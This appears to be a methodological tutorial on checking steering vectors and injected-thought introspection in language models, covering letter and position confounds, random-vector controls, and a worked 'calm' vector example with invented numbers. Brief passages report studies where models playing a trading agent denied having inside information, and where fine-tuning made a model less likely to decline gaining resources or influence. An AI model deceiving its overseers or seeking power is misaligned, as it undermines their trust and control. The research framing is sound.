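A test that asks where the injection occurred doesn't require the model to name a concept. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B ten short sentences and injected a vector only at the tokens of one. They began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and took the number with the highest logit as the model's guess.

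They ran each trial ten times with the same sentences, moving the injection to a different sentence each time. A model that always answers "3" is right once in ten runs, and so is a model that always picks the sentence about a squirrel. Cycling the injection through every position therefore prevents a preference for one position or sentence from raising accuracy above 10%. Accuracy reached 88% when they injected at layer 2, and fell to 10% or lower from layer 11 onwards.

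A model may succeed at this task simply because the injected sentence looks odd to it, though a comment on *skepticism about introspection in llms* argues that success must imply genuine access to internal states. In a version with five sentences, Hahami and colleagues examined the attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. After an injection at layer 2, every head in layer 3 increased its attention to the injected sentence more than to any other. A model could use that signal to answer many questions about which sentence stands out. A researcher can test this by adding spelling mistakes to a sentence that has no injection and checking whether the model picks it.

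In the strength-comparison task, researchers inject the same vector into two sentences, more strongly into one. The model must say which injection is stronger. The researchers then swap the strengths and ask again. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In their newer fine-tuning paper, Hahami and colleagues report results on both tasks for three untrained Llama models. They give the average over all combinations of layer and strength, and the result for the best combination.

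| Model | Location, average | Location, best | Strength, average | Strength, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 100% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Chance | 10% | – | 50% | – |

The average and the best score give opposite impressions of the larger models. The average includes late layers, where few layers remain for the injection to affect the answer, so it depends heavily on which layers the researchers tested. Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result. For Llama-1B, the location task appears to have covered 24 combinations with 500 guesses each, and the best of 24 would reach about 12.6% if all the guesses were random and independent.

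### Why Llama-1B scored 30.2%

Before training on the location task, Llama-1B's average on the strength task was far below the stated chance level. After training, it rose to 52.2%. Hahami and colleagues present this rise as a skill carrying over to a task the model had not practised. But 52.2% is close to chance, so the claim depends on why the model scored so low before training.

The scoring rule makes a position lock a less plausible explanation than it first seems. According to the paper's appendix, the score is the share of individual answers that are correct, with each pair of sentences tested in both orders. A model that always answers "1" therefore scores exactly 50%. The table compares this rule with a stricter one that counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right.

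| Behaviour | Share of answers correct | Share of pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the stronger injection | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always answers "1" | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the weaker injection | 0% | 0% |

Under the stated rule, 30.2% means that the model picked the weaker injection about 70% of the time. The model would then be sensitive to strength but choose in the wrong direction. One possible cause is that a very strong injection, such as the 50 in the tested pair of 10 and 50, garbles the sentence and the model avoids it. In that case, training would have removed this avoidance rather than taught the model to compare strengths.

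The other possibility is that the scores do not follow the stated rule. If the code counted only pairs with both answers right, 30.2% would be slightly better than random guessing. *Detecting the Disturbance* describes its scoring ambiguously. It calls a trial correct only if both answers are right, but then averages over the two answers and gives chance as 50%. Its late-layer average of 47% is more consistent with scoring each answer separately.

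There are other reasons to check the newer scores. An appendix gives exactly 10.0% on both tasks for three trained versions of Llama-8B, while the main text gives 16.8% and 44.1% for one of those versions. A model that always gives the same number would score 10% on the location task but should score 50% on the strength task.

The paper does not explain the 30.2%, and the averages are not enough to explain it. The researcher could find the explanation by counting the pairs where the model was right twice, wrong twice, or gave the same number twice, along with any answers other than "1" or "2". The researcher should also use a two-sided test, because a score reliably below chance shows that the answers depend on the injection.

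### Changed activations and odd text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. On some trials they injected a concept into the model's activations, and on others they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. The model first had only two possible answers, that someone had changed its internal state or that nothing had happened. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reported a change on many injected trials and few ordinary ones, but they also reported a change when only the prompt was odd.

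Singh and colleagues then added a third answer option, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance and mostly chose the internal change. Gemma-3-27B strongly favoured "no intervention". Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported either kind of intervention, and when it did, it did not distinguish between them.

A model that nearly always gives its favourite answer will score near one in three, even if its probabilities differ a little between conditions. Comparing the rows of the confusion matrix is therefore more informative than accuracy. Singh and colleagues, who randomised the order of the options, found no reliable difference between the rows for injections and odd prompts either. However, detection varied widely between concepts, so the averages are imprecise.

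Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raise a different objection. An odd prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that confuses the two conditions may have access to its internal state but not know what caused the change. Singh and colleagues themselves say that their findings don't rule out some form of introspection.

A model could find the changed sentence from a general sense that something is odd, but picking the right concept from a shuffled list requires information about the content. The concept result is therefore still evidence that the injected content influenced the answer, but it is not evidence that the model recognised an injection.

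For the "calm" vector, the researcher could inject vectors for several states and ask the model to pick the injected one from a numbered list. If it picks "calm" on the calm trials more often than the permutation test predicts, the vector carries content that the model can use. She should then ask the same question without injecting a vector, after a passage about calm people. If the model picks "calm" just as often, she would expect the same result from a vector that carries only the topic.

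## Changing the answer labels to see what the intervention moves

An intervention may act more strongly on one answer label than on another. For example, the "calm" vector could raise the log-odds of "calm" when that answer is option A and lower them when it is option B. The researcher can relabel the answers, keep the vector fixed, and check whether the shift follows the judgement ("calm") or the label (A).

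### Steering that works better for some labels

Tan and colleagues measured how quickly the log-odds of the target answer rose as they increased a vector's strength. When they built their vectors, they randomised which letter stood for the target answer, and in the yes-or-no datasets they also balanced "Yes" and "No". A constant difference between A and B should therefore have cancelled out in the average over training pairs. The vectors still worked better with some labels than with others. The models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", but the favoured letter varied by dataset. It was B in one about accepting a new, neutral goal and A in one about self-awareness.

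Tan and colleagues call this a steerability bias. It explained much of the variation between items in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Datasets that steered well on Llama 2 7B also tended to steer well on Qwen 1.5 14B (a rank correlation of 0.77), so Tan and colleagues attribute steerability mostly to the dataset rather than the model.

Correcting for the model's baseline preferences cannot remove this bias. In the invented example below, the unsteered model prefers option A by 0.4 nats, and the researcher subtracts that preference from every measurement.

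| Log-odds of "calm" | "calm" is A | "calm" is B |
|---|---|---|
| Without vector | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| With vector | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| **Shift** | **+1.0** | **−0.4** |
| Without vector, corrected | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| With vector, corrected | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| **Shift, corrected** | **+1.0** | **−0.4** |

The correction makes the two unsteered results equal, but it cancels out of the shifts, which is where the bias lies.

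### Separating concept and letter effects in a shift

The half-sum and half-difference that separate baseline preferences also work on shifts. Let *c* be the vector's effect on "calm" and *a* its effect on option A:

**c + a = 1.0**

**c − a = −0.4**

The concept effect is (1.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 nats, and the letter effect is (1.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7 nats. The letter effect includes any effect of position, because A is also listed first. If the researcher had tested only with "calm" as A, she would have reported more than three times the concept effect, and with only "calm" as B, she would have concluded that the vector makes the model tenser.

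This calculation assumes that the vector pushes towards A by the same amount in both versions. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose instead that a vector amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. They built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B on two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety. The answer the model initially favoured gained more from the vector, even when that answer was wrong.

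Amplification would explain the invented example almost as well as a push towards A. A vector that multiplied the baseline log-odds by 2.7 would produce shifts of +1.0 and −0.3. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs items on which the model favours "tense" even when "calm" is option A. On those items, a push towards A would raise the log-odds of "calm", while amplification would lower them. She should not assume amplification. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the steering result on only one model, and some of the injected-thought experiments suggested that vectors weaken preferences.

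### How common unreliable steering is, and what may cause it

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all items against the intended direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Every kind worked on average and none was clearly best, although vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions.

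Braun and colleagues found that a vector worked better when the differences between its training pairs pointed the same way. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector's direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of separation correlates with steerability across model families, after controlling for major confounders. These measures help predict which datasets will steer well, but they do not explain why one letter would respond more than another within a dataset.

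Using a stronger vector is not a good remedy. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but it often made the model's text incoherent or off topic.

Letter effects more likely come from the training contrast. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets of prompts used to build a vector often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the vector can encode any of these differences. A vector can also encode answer position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), steering Llama-3.2-3B while it wrote multiple-choice questions moved the correct answer from A towards B, though it sometimes also changed the question's meaning.

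Li and colleagues compared the stereotype vector that lowered Qwen2.5-7B's answer rate with a direction calculated from the model's gradients, which should change the choice between the two people most directly. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.016, so a vector derived from a contrast can point far from the direction it was meant to capture.

### The cross-encoding test

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests the letter explanation directly, with three answers instead of two. Its main dataset is NormBank, a collection of social situations labelled "taboo", "normal" or "expected". Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

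The researchers first fixed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They built each vector from the model's activations just before it answered, using pairs of situations that shared a setting and a behaviour but had different labels. The vector from "taboo" to "expected" should make the model judge behaviour as more expected, but it could equally move the answer from A to C. Unlike Tan and colleagues, the researchers deliberately left this fixed link between judgement and letter in the training data.

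They then kept the vector, its layer and its strength fixed, and reassigned the letters on new situations. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, a vector that moves the judgement should raise A relative to B, while a vector that moves the original letters should still raise C relative to A.

Relabelling might also make the model more sensitive to any disturbance. To allow for this, the researchers added five random vectors of the same length under each assignment and subtracted the average shift they produced. The table gives the adjusted shifts in nats, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of judgements. The bottom row is calculated from the rows above it.

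| Judgements under A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| **Average of all six** | **3.60** | **1.02** |

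Under the original assignment, the two measures are identical, so the shift of 4.63 could reflect either the judgement or the letters. Under each of the other five assignments, the shift towards the original letter was the larger of the two.

The −0.33 can hide a useful effect of the vector on the judgement, because once the letters have moved, a push from A to C can count against the intended judgement. Across all six assignments, each judgement appears under each letter equally often, so this interference averages out. By these averages, about 3.6 nats come from the letters and 1.0 from the judgement. Their sum, 4.6 nats, is almost exactly the shift under the original assignment, so the assumption that the two effects add holds well in this case.

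### Separating letters from rows

In that test, A was always in the first row and C in the third, so a push towards C could have been a push towards the third row. To separate the effects of label and row, the researchers combined the six assignments of judgements with three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions. They call a label's place in its set its index, so A, X and 1 all have index 1.

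For example, one condition uses X for expected, Y for taboo and Z for normal, and lists them in the order Z, X, Y. The vector from "taboo" to "expected" originally ran from A in the first row to C in the third. In this condition, it should raise X relative to Y if it follows the judgement, Z relative to X if it follows the index, and Y relative to Z if it follows the row.

A model that doesn't understand the new labels cannot follow the judgement, whatever the vector does. The researchers therefore asked each model nine questions about every assignment, such as "Which identifier means taboo?" They required at least 80% correct answers, which in practice meant eight of nine, and each correct label also had to outscore the alternatives. Of the 72 combinations of model, assignment and label set, 62 passed. Llama and Mistral accounted for all ten failures. These are the average shifts in nats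 for the combinations that passed:

| Model | Judgement | Index | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index effect exceeded the row effect in every model. It also exceeded the judgement effect in three models, but in Qwen the judgement effect was larger. Including the failed combinations did not change the ranking of the effects within any model.

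However, these shifts don't include the random-vector adjustment, so a general push towards certain labels could contribute to the index effect. The models were also poor at the task itself, classifying only 47% to 51% of situations correctly without steering, compared with 33% by chance. To check whether weak understanding explained the result, the researchers kept only the 309 pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six letter assignments. On these pairs, the index effect still exceeded the judgement effect by 0.43 nats.

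Most of the index effect was tied to the letters used to build the vector. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 nats with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Using other labels therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

The researchers also looked for the part of the steering vector responsible for the letter effect. For each prompt, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the logit of one letter relative to another. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of this sensitivity. They then split the vector into the component along these directions and the remainder.

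The component contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3% of its index effect, while the remainder retained 1.0% of the effect with 84.6% of the squared length. This is partly because the researchers chose the directions for their influence on the letters. But a random vector in several thousand dimensions would have less than 0.5% of its squared length in so few directions, so the steering vector was strongly aligned with the chosen directions.

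Removing the component did not reveal a strong effect on the judgement. Measured as a difference in probability, the judgement effect was 0.018 for the whole vector and 0.006 for the remainder. Building the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, also nearly eliminated the index effect, from 0.218 to 0.004. That vector had little effect on the judgement either (0.007), so avoiding the answer options did not produce a working vector.

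The result also depended on the layer. Halfway through the models, the vectors shifted the judgement slightly more than they shifted the preference for a letter, but at three quarters of the depth, the point used in the main experiment, they shifted the letter preference more. A researcher who finds a letter effect can therefore try an earlier layer before giving up on the vector.

### Other methods and datasets

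Inference-Time Intervention, another steering method, also favoured the original letters on NormBank under all five reassignments. This result covers three models and excludes Llama, which the method failed to move towards the target even under the original assignment.

On MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the four models again favoured the letters on average, but Qwen again favoured the judgement. Understanding the question may not be enough to make a model follow the judgement. Qwen was generally the most accurate of the four on this task, but Gemma was also fairly accurate, at 64% to 67%, and had the strongest tendency to follow the letters.

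Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. On average, the vectors followed the judgement more than the letters under every reassignment. Either the task or the steering depth could explain the difference. For three of the four models, the researchers steered at about half the model's depth, where the NormBank vectors had also followed the judgement more.

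### Lettered answers and open text

A vector that still works when the answer letters change may not affect what the model writes. The researchers reproduced three of Panickssery and colleagues' vectors on Llama 2 Chat and compared their effects on lettered questions and open-ended answers. They took the median of three language models' ratings, from 0 to 10, of the behaviour in each of 918 open-ended answers. On 180 of these answers, the ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of human annotators who did not know which answers came from a steered model.

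| Behaviour | Model size | Lettered shift (nats) | Open-text change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

The lettered and open-text columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the directions of the effects can be compared. In open text, only hallucination in the larger model and sycophancy in the smaller one changed clearly. The sycophancy vector made the smaller model's writing more sycophantic, but it would have failed a lettered test. These results are stronger evidence that the two formats can give different results, which Pres and colleagues had illustrated with single replies.

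The refusal vector is the more worrying case because it had no clear effect on open text, even though its forced-choice effect survived swapping A and B. After the swap, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their original effect, so the effect depended on the content of the answers rather than their labels. The refusal scores on open text may have had no room to change. One of the three raters recorded an average change of exactly zero for refusal, with a confidence interval of zero width, as would happen if every answer already scored at one end of the scale. A positive control, such as an instruction to refuse, could have tested this explanation.

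### Interpreting a shift that follows the judgement or the letter

If the vector shifts answers toward "calm" whether that option is labelled A, B, X or Y, a preference for one letter cannot explain the shift. This supports the claim that the vector controls the judgement in lettered questions. But the option expressing that judgement always contains the word "calm", so a vector that promotes "calm" and related words could pass the same test by making the model choose whichever option contains them.

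The cross-encoding study includes a vector of this kind, built from prompts that contained only a label, such as "taboo" or "expected", and no situation to judge. When the model had to answer with the label itself, this vector produced a shift of 2.62 nats, almost as large as the original vector's 2.85. With lettered or coded answers, the shift was only 0.11 to 0.28 nats. Word promotion is therefore a less plausible explanation for large shifts on lettered answers than for shifts on direct answers, but it could still explain small ones.

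The researchers also tested whether steering helped the models tell matched situations apart, such as the chef and the engineer on the boat. Neither the original vector nor a version built with balanced letters improved the models' average ability to rank the more expected situation higher. A vector can thus consistently push a model toward the answer "expected" without improving its judgement of what is expected. Similarly, the "calm" vector might make the model pick "calm" more often, including when it judges a tense character in a passage.

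A vector may still carry the concept even if its shift follows the letter. On NormBank, about 1.0 nat of the shift was still attributable to the judgement after averaging over the six assignments. The effect was clearer when the researchers built a vector under each assignment, averaged the six vectors and rescaled the result to the original length. With this averaged vector, the shift under the original letters fell from 4.62 nats to 1.26, while the shift for direct answers rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

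With this balanced vector, Llama and Gemma switched from following the index to following the judgement, while Mistral still followed the index slightly more than the judgement. So the activations already contained information about the judgement, but the letter effect was much larger. Balancing is a sensible fix for a vector that follows the letters, but Tan and colleagues' results show that a balanced vector needs the same test.

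### Which encodings to run first

Few researchers need all 108 conditions. With two options, the most valuable step is to run every item with the original and swapped letters, both with and without the vector. This takes four prompts per item and separates the concept effect from the combined effect of letter and position. Before starting, the researcher should ask the unsteered model which letter means "calm", because if the model misreads the labels, the vector's effect will appear to follow the labels.

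With three options, a researcher can use the original assignment and the two rotations that move every judgement to a new letter. On NormBank, these three assignments give average shifts of 3.57 nats for the letters and 1.11 for the judgement, close to the 3.60 and 1.02 from all six. Swapping only two letters leaves the third judgement under its original letter, which explains why the shift towards the judgement was still 2.18 when "taboo" remained under A.

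The remaining checks can run on a few dozen items, in an order that depends on the result.

| Result of the letter swap | Next encoding | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large letter effect | List B before A | Does the vector move the letter or the position? |
| Large letter effect | Use X and Y instead of A and B | Is the effect tied to the letters used to build the vector? |
| Large concept effect | Replace "calm" and "tense" with "at ease" and "on edge" | Does the effect depend on particular words? |
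| Large concept effect | Ask about a tense character in a passage | Does the vector favour "calm" even when it is the wrong answer? |

She should also run several random vectors of the same length under the encodings she uses, because a single random vector may happen to push the model toward one letter. If she can run only one check beyond the letter swap, she should read what the model writes without options, because even a shift that persists after the swap may not appear in that writing, as the refusal vector shows.

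## From the checks to a verdict: a complete worked example

Before the researcher uses the "calm" vector in her cheating experiment, she has to decide whether it makes the model calmer. This section follows one test from plan to verdict, using numbers invented for the example.

### The claim and the pass marks

She first writes down the claim that, with reasoning switched off, adding this vector at layer 16 and strength 4 makes the model more likely to describe itself as calm and makes its writing calmer. She chose the layer and strength using separate pilot items.

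Each of her 60 test items places the model in a brief scenario, such as working through a backlog of complaints, and asks whether "calm" or "tense" better describes the model. Her 60 control questions offer the same two words but ask which one appears on a card drawn from a box. Becoming calmer gives the model no reason to answer the control questions differently, so a shift towards "calm" on them would suggest that it favours the word itself.

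She then sets a pass mark for each check and decides what she will do if the test misses it.

| Check, in order | Pass mark | If the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Content preference between −2 and +2 nats on at least 80% of items; median candidate mass at least 0.5 | Repair the items |
| Swaps | Average preference for option A below 2 nats | Change the format |
| Positive control | An instruction to answer as someone "slightly calmer than usual" raises "calm" | Repair the items or change the format |
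| Intervention | Concept shift larger than the random vectors' and larger than the letter shift | Change the format if the letter shift is larger; otherwise make no claim of an effect |
| Control questions | Concept shift larger than on the control questions | Withhold the conclusion |
| Written answers | Blind raters score the steered replies as calmer | Limit the claim to lettered questions |

"Raises", "larger than the random vectors'", "larger than on the control questions" and "calmer" all mean that the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero. She tries the vector fourth so that she can still repair the test before seeing the result she hopes for.

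She also decides that a shift below 0.5 nats is too small to matter. A shift of 0.5 nats would move the probability of an answer from 50% to 62%. To choose the number of items, she uses the smallest detectable change, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines as 2.8 standard errors. In her pilot, the difference between the "calm" vector's shift and the random vectors' shift had a standard deviation of 1.4 nats across items. Sixty items give a standard error of 0.18 nats, so she should detect a difference of 0.5 nats about 80% of the time.

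She uses the same margin to decide whether she may report an effect as absent or negligible. The 90% interval must lie entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. Such a margin is most meaningful when the researcher sets it before measuring. Kaplan uses reference bounds of ±5 percentage points but acknowledges that he did not fix them beforehand. Shkolnikov (2026) set his margin in advance in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*.

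A dated record makes the pass marks credible. For *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), the researchers committed their predictions and a numeric pass mark for each to version control before computing any result on held-out data, and the paper reports every miss. A researcher who finds that a mark is missing can add it late and disclose the change. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) discloses that its researchers fixed one criterion only after checking how well the answers could be read. It also calls one of its hypotheses uninformative and labels its steering results exploratory.

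### The results

On the unmodified model, 53 of the 60 items have a content preference inside the range, and the median candidate mass is at least 0.93 in every run. The instruction to be slightly calmer raises the preference for "calm" by 0.9 nats (95% interval 0.5 to 1.3). The test therefore passes its first and third checks. The table gives the average log-odds for "calm" in each order, along with the content and letter parts from the swap calculation. The random-vector figures are averages over five vectors of the same length as the "calm" vector.

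| | "calm" is A | "calm" is B | Content | Letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "Calm" vector | +1.6 | +0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Random vectors | +0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Shift from the "calm" vector** | **+1.0** | **+0.6** | **0.8** | **0.2** |
| Shift from the random vectors | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Shift from the "calm" vector on control questions | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

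The baseline preference for A is 0.4 nats, well below the threshold of 2. It is still larger than the content preference, so on these averages the unmodified model chooses A in both orders. If she had scored only the top choice, she might have called the model locked and abandoned a usable test. With the vector, the model chooses "calm" whichever letter labels it.

The vector's concept shift is (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 nats, and its letter shift is (1.0 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2. The letter shift is also 0.2 on the control questions, which suggests that the vector pushes slightly towards A whatever the question.

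### Two comparisons that each leave 0.7

Subtracting the random vectors' concept shift leaves 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 nats, the part specific to this vector. Subtracting the concept shift on the control questions also leaves 0.7 nats, the part specific to questions about the model's state.

She might be tempted to subtract both and report 0.6. But the two corrections may overlap. If adding any vector raises "calm" by 0.1 on every question, the same 0.1 appears in both comparisons, and she would remove it twice. To combine them she needs one more condition, the random vectors on the control questions. If *r* is the concept shift in that condition, then:

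**combined estimate = (0.8 − 0.1) − (0.1 − r) = 0.6 + r**

The combined estimate is 0.7 with *r* = 0.1 and 0.6 with *r* = 0. She did not run this condition, so she reports the two comparisons separately.

### Uncertainty across items

The shifts vary a good deal between items, and she calculates the uncertainty from that variation.

| Quantity | Estimate (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
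| Letter shift | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Concept shift minus random vectors | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Concept shift minus control questions | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The last interval is wider because the control questions are different items, so the variation in both sets adds up. She can, however, compare the "calm" and random vectors on the same item. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also subtracts the random vectors' effect item by item within the same answer encoding. Its results barely depended on which of its five random vectors the researchers used.

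Her sample size is 60, no matter how many times she measured each item. Kaplan, who tests six paraphrases of each question, likewise resamples whole questions to get his intervals. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

A very small test can serve only as a pilot. *Under Pressure* (2026) measured how a "pressure" vector changed the choice between A and B on four prompts, and called the result a pilot. With four items and the standard deviation of 1.4 nats assumed here, the 95% interval would extend 2.2 nats on either side of the estimate.

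### The conclusion as it should appear in a paper

For the written check, the model writes one reply to each of 60 open-ended prompts with the vector and one without. Raters who do not know which replies are steered score calmness from 0 to 10. The steered replies score 0.8 points higher (0.3 to 1.3), so the test passes every check. Her paper could say:

> We asked the model 60 two-option questions about its own state, with reasoning off. The "calm" vector raised the log-odds of "calm" over "tense" by 0.8 nats, averaged over both letter orders (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). This shift was 0.7 nats larger than the shift from random vectors of the same length (0.3 to 1.1) and 0.7 nats larger than the shift on control questions (0.2 to 1.2). The vector also moved answers towards option A by 0.2 nats (0.0 to 0.4). Blind raters scored the steered model's open-ended replies 0.8 points calmer on a ten-point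 scale (0.3 to 1.3). At this layer and strength, the vector makes the model's self-descriptions and writing calmer. We did not test whether it changes other states, such as agreeableness.

She can say that the effect is above zero, but not that it exceeds her margin of 0.5 nats, because the intervals for both comparisons extend below that margin.

A report should give the average alongside the result for each order. Shkolnikov found that two models playing a trading agent were more inclined to deny having had inside information when the manager did not already know about it. For Gemma 4 26B, the effect averaged 33 percentage points, but was 59 with positively worded questions and 8 with negatively worded ones. He advises against quoting the average without these separate results.

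The claim should state whether reasoning was on or off, because this can change the result. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would decline options that expanded its own resources or influence. With reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often than the same model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point, which his test could not distinguish from zero. If the cheating task will run with reasoning on, the researcher has to repeat her test that way.

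### Three ways the same test could have failed

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed input | Original | New | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline content preference | 0.2 | 4.2 | "Calm" rises only from 98.5% to 99.3% | Repair the items |
| Vector result when "calm" is B | +0.4 | −1.0 | Concept shift 0.1, letter shift 0.9 | Change the format |
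| Shifts on control questions | +0.3, −0.1 | +0.9, +0.5 | Only 0.1 remains after subtracting the controls | Withhold the conclusion |

**Ceiling.** The vector still adds 0.8 nats, which she could measure from exact probabilities, but if she could only sample answers, she would need about 2,500 in each condition to detect the change. She can see the problem in the baseline check, before she runs the vector. She can repair the items by making the situations more stressful, so that "tense" becomes a plausible answer, and then start again from the baseline.

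**Lock.** With the vector, the model picks A in both orders. If she had tested only with "calm" as A, she would still have seen a shift of +1.0. More items of the same kind would measure the letter effect more precisely but would not reduce it. She should change the format, for example by using labels that were not used to build the vector or by scoring the answer text. The new format needs its own baseline and positive control.

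**Response bias.** The concept shift on the control questions is now 0.7 nats, so the vector promotes "calm" even when it is only the word on a card. The comparison with random vectors still leaves a shift of 0.7 nats, because random vectors don't promote the word in this way. The two comparisons test different things, and she needs to pass both. She should report that the vector promotes the word, but not claim that it makes the model calmer. Calmer written replies would be separate evidence if the raters judged more than the vocabulary.

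Repairing a test after a failure is legitimate if the failure stays in the record. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) specified in advance what would follow from each missed criterion and never lowered a threshold. Three of its checks failed, and each failure shaped the next stage. Stopping is also a result, as in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), where one stage ended before its planned causal experiment because the model had not passed a strict behavioural screen.

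### When the check fails but the outcome changes

Suppose the "calm" vector fails the check but the model still cheats less. Fukui (2026) faced a real case of this kind in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*. He simulated groups of ten language-model agents under increasingly coercive demands in a residential facility. In some runs, every agent received a prefix of about 200 tokens telling it to refuse harmful requests and protect human dignity. His main outcome was a "collective pathology" index, which rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. With Llama 3.3 70B, the prefix lowered the index in English but raised it in Japanese, a reversal he calls "alignment backfire".

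The manipulation check required the prefix to raise the number of protective words by more than 20%. Fukui had calibrated this rule in a pilot with Llama, whose English runs met it with a ratio of 1.28. He then tested two more models. Both passed a small pilot with three runs per condition, but the check failed in all four cells of the main experiment.

| Model and language | Protective words, with prefix ÷ without | Effect on the pathology index (Hedges' *g*) | 95% interval |
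|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 1.00 | −1.21 | −2.38 to −0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Japanese | 0.74 | −0.50 | −1.27 to +0.37 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, English | 1.17 | −0.62 | −1.64 to +0.21 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Japanese | 0.99 | −0.14 | −1.10 to +0.68 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between the two conditions, measured in standard deviations. The index fell in every cell, but the change was clear only for GPT-4o-mini in English.

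Fukui interprets the results as showing that the prefix affected these models through something other than protective speech. The clear result for GPT-4o-mini in English supports part of this interpretation, since the prefix changed the index but not the count of protective words. However, the models may simply have obeyed the prefix's ban on sexually explicit content. Sexual content is one component of the index, so obeying the ban would lower the index without making an agent more protective.

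The other possibility is that a rule calibrated on Llama did not suit the later models. GPT-4o-mini used about 309 protective words per English run without the prefix, more than Llama used with it (288), so it may have had little room for a 20% rise. That would not explain GPT-4o-mini's 26% fall in Japanese. A raw count also falls if the agents write less. Qwen's English ratio of 1.17 was just below the 1.20 threshold, and Fukui gives no interval for it.

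The standard is also in doubt. Fukui's main text reports ratios for Llama of 1.63 in Japanese and 2.41 in English, while his supplement reports 1.02 and 1.28. If the supplement is right, Llama would have failed the check in Japanese, the language where the backfire appeared.

It is at least as plausible that the check fits these models poorly as that the prefix works through a new psychological route, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Fukui concedes that the prefix may not have influenced the two models, and calls his account of their different strategies hypothesis-generating. A positive control on each model, such as a direct instruction to protect the others, would help. If the instruction raised the count by 20% and the prefix did not, the check would be sound and the case for another route stronger. If the instruction also failed to raise the count, the check would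 be unsuitable for that model.

Until then, we can conclude only that adding the prefix lowered the index for GPT-4o-mini in English. That conclusion does not depend on the check, because the prefix was the only planned difference between the runs. The check matters for the further claim that the prefix worked by making the agents more protective.

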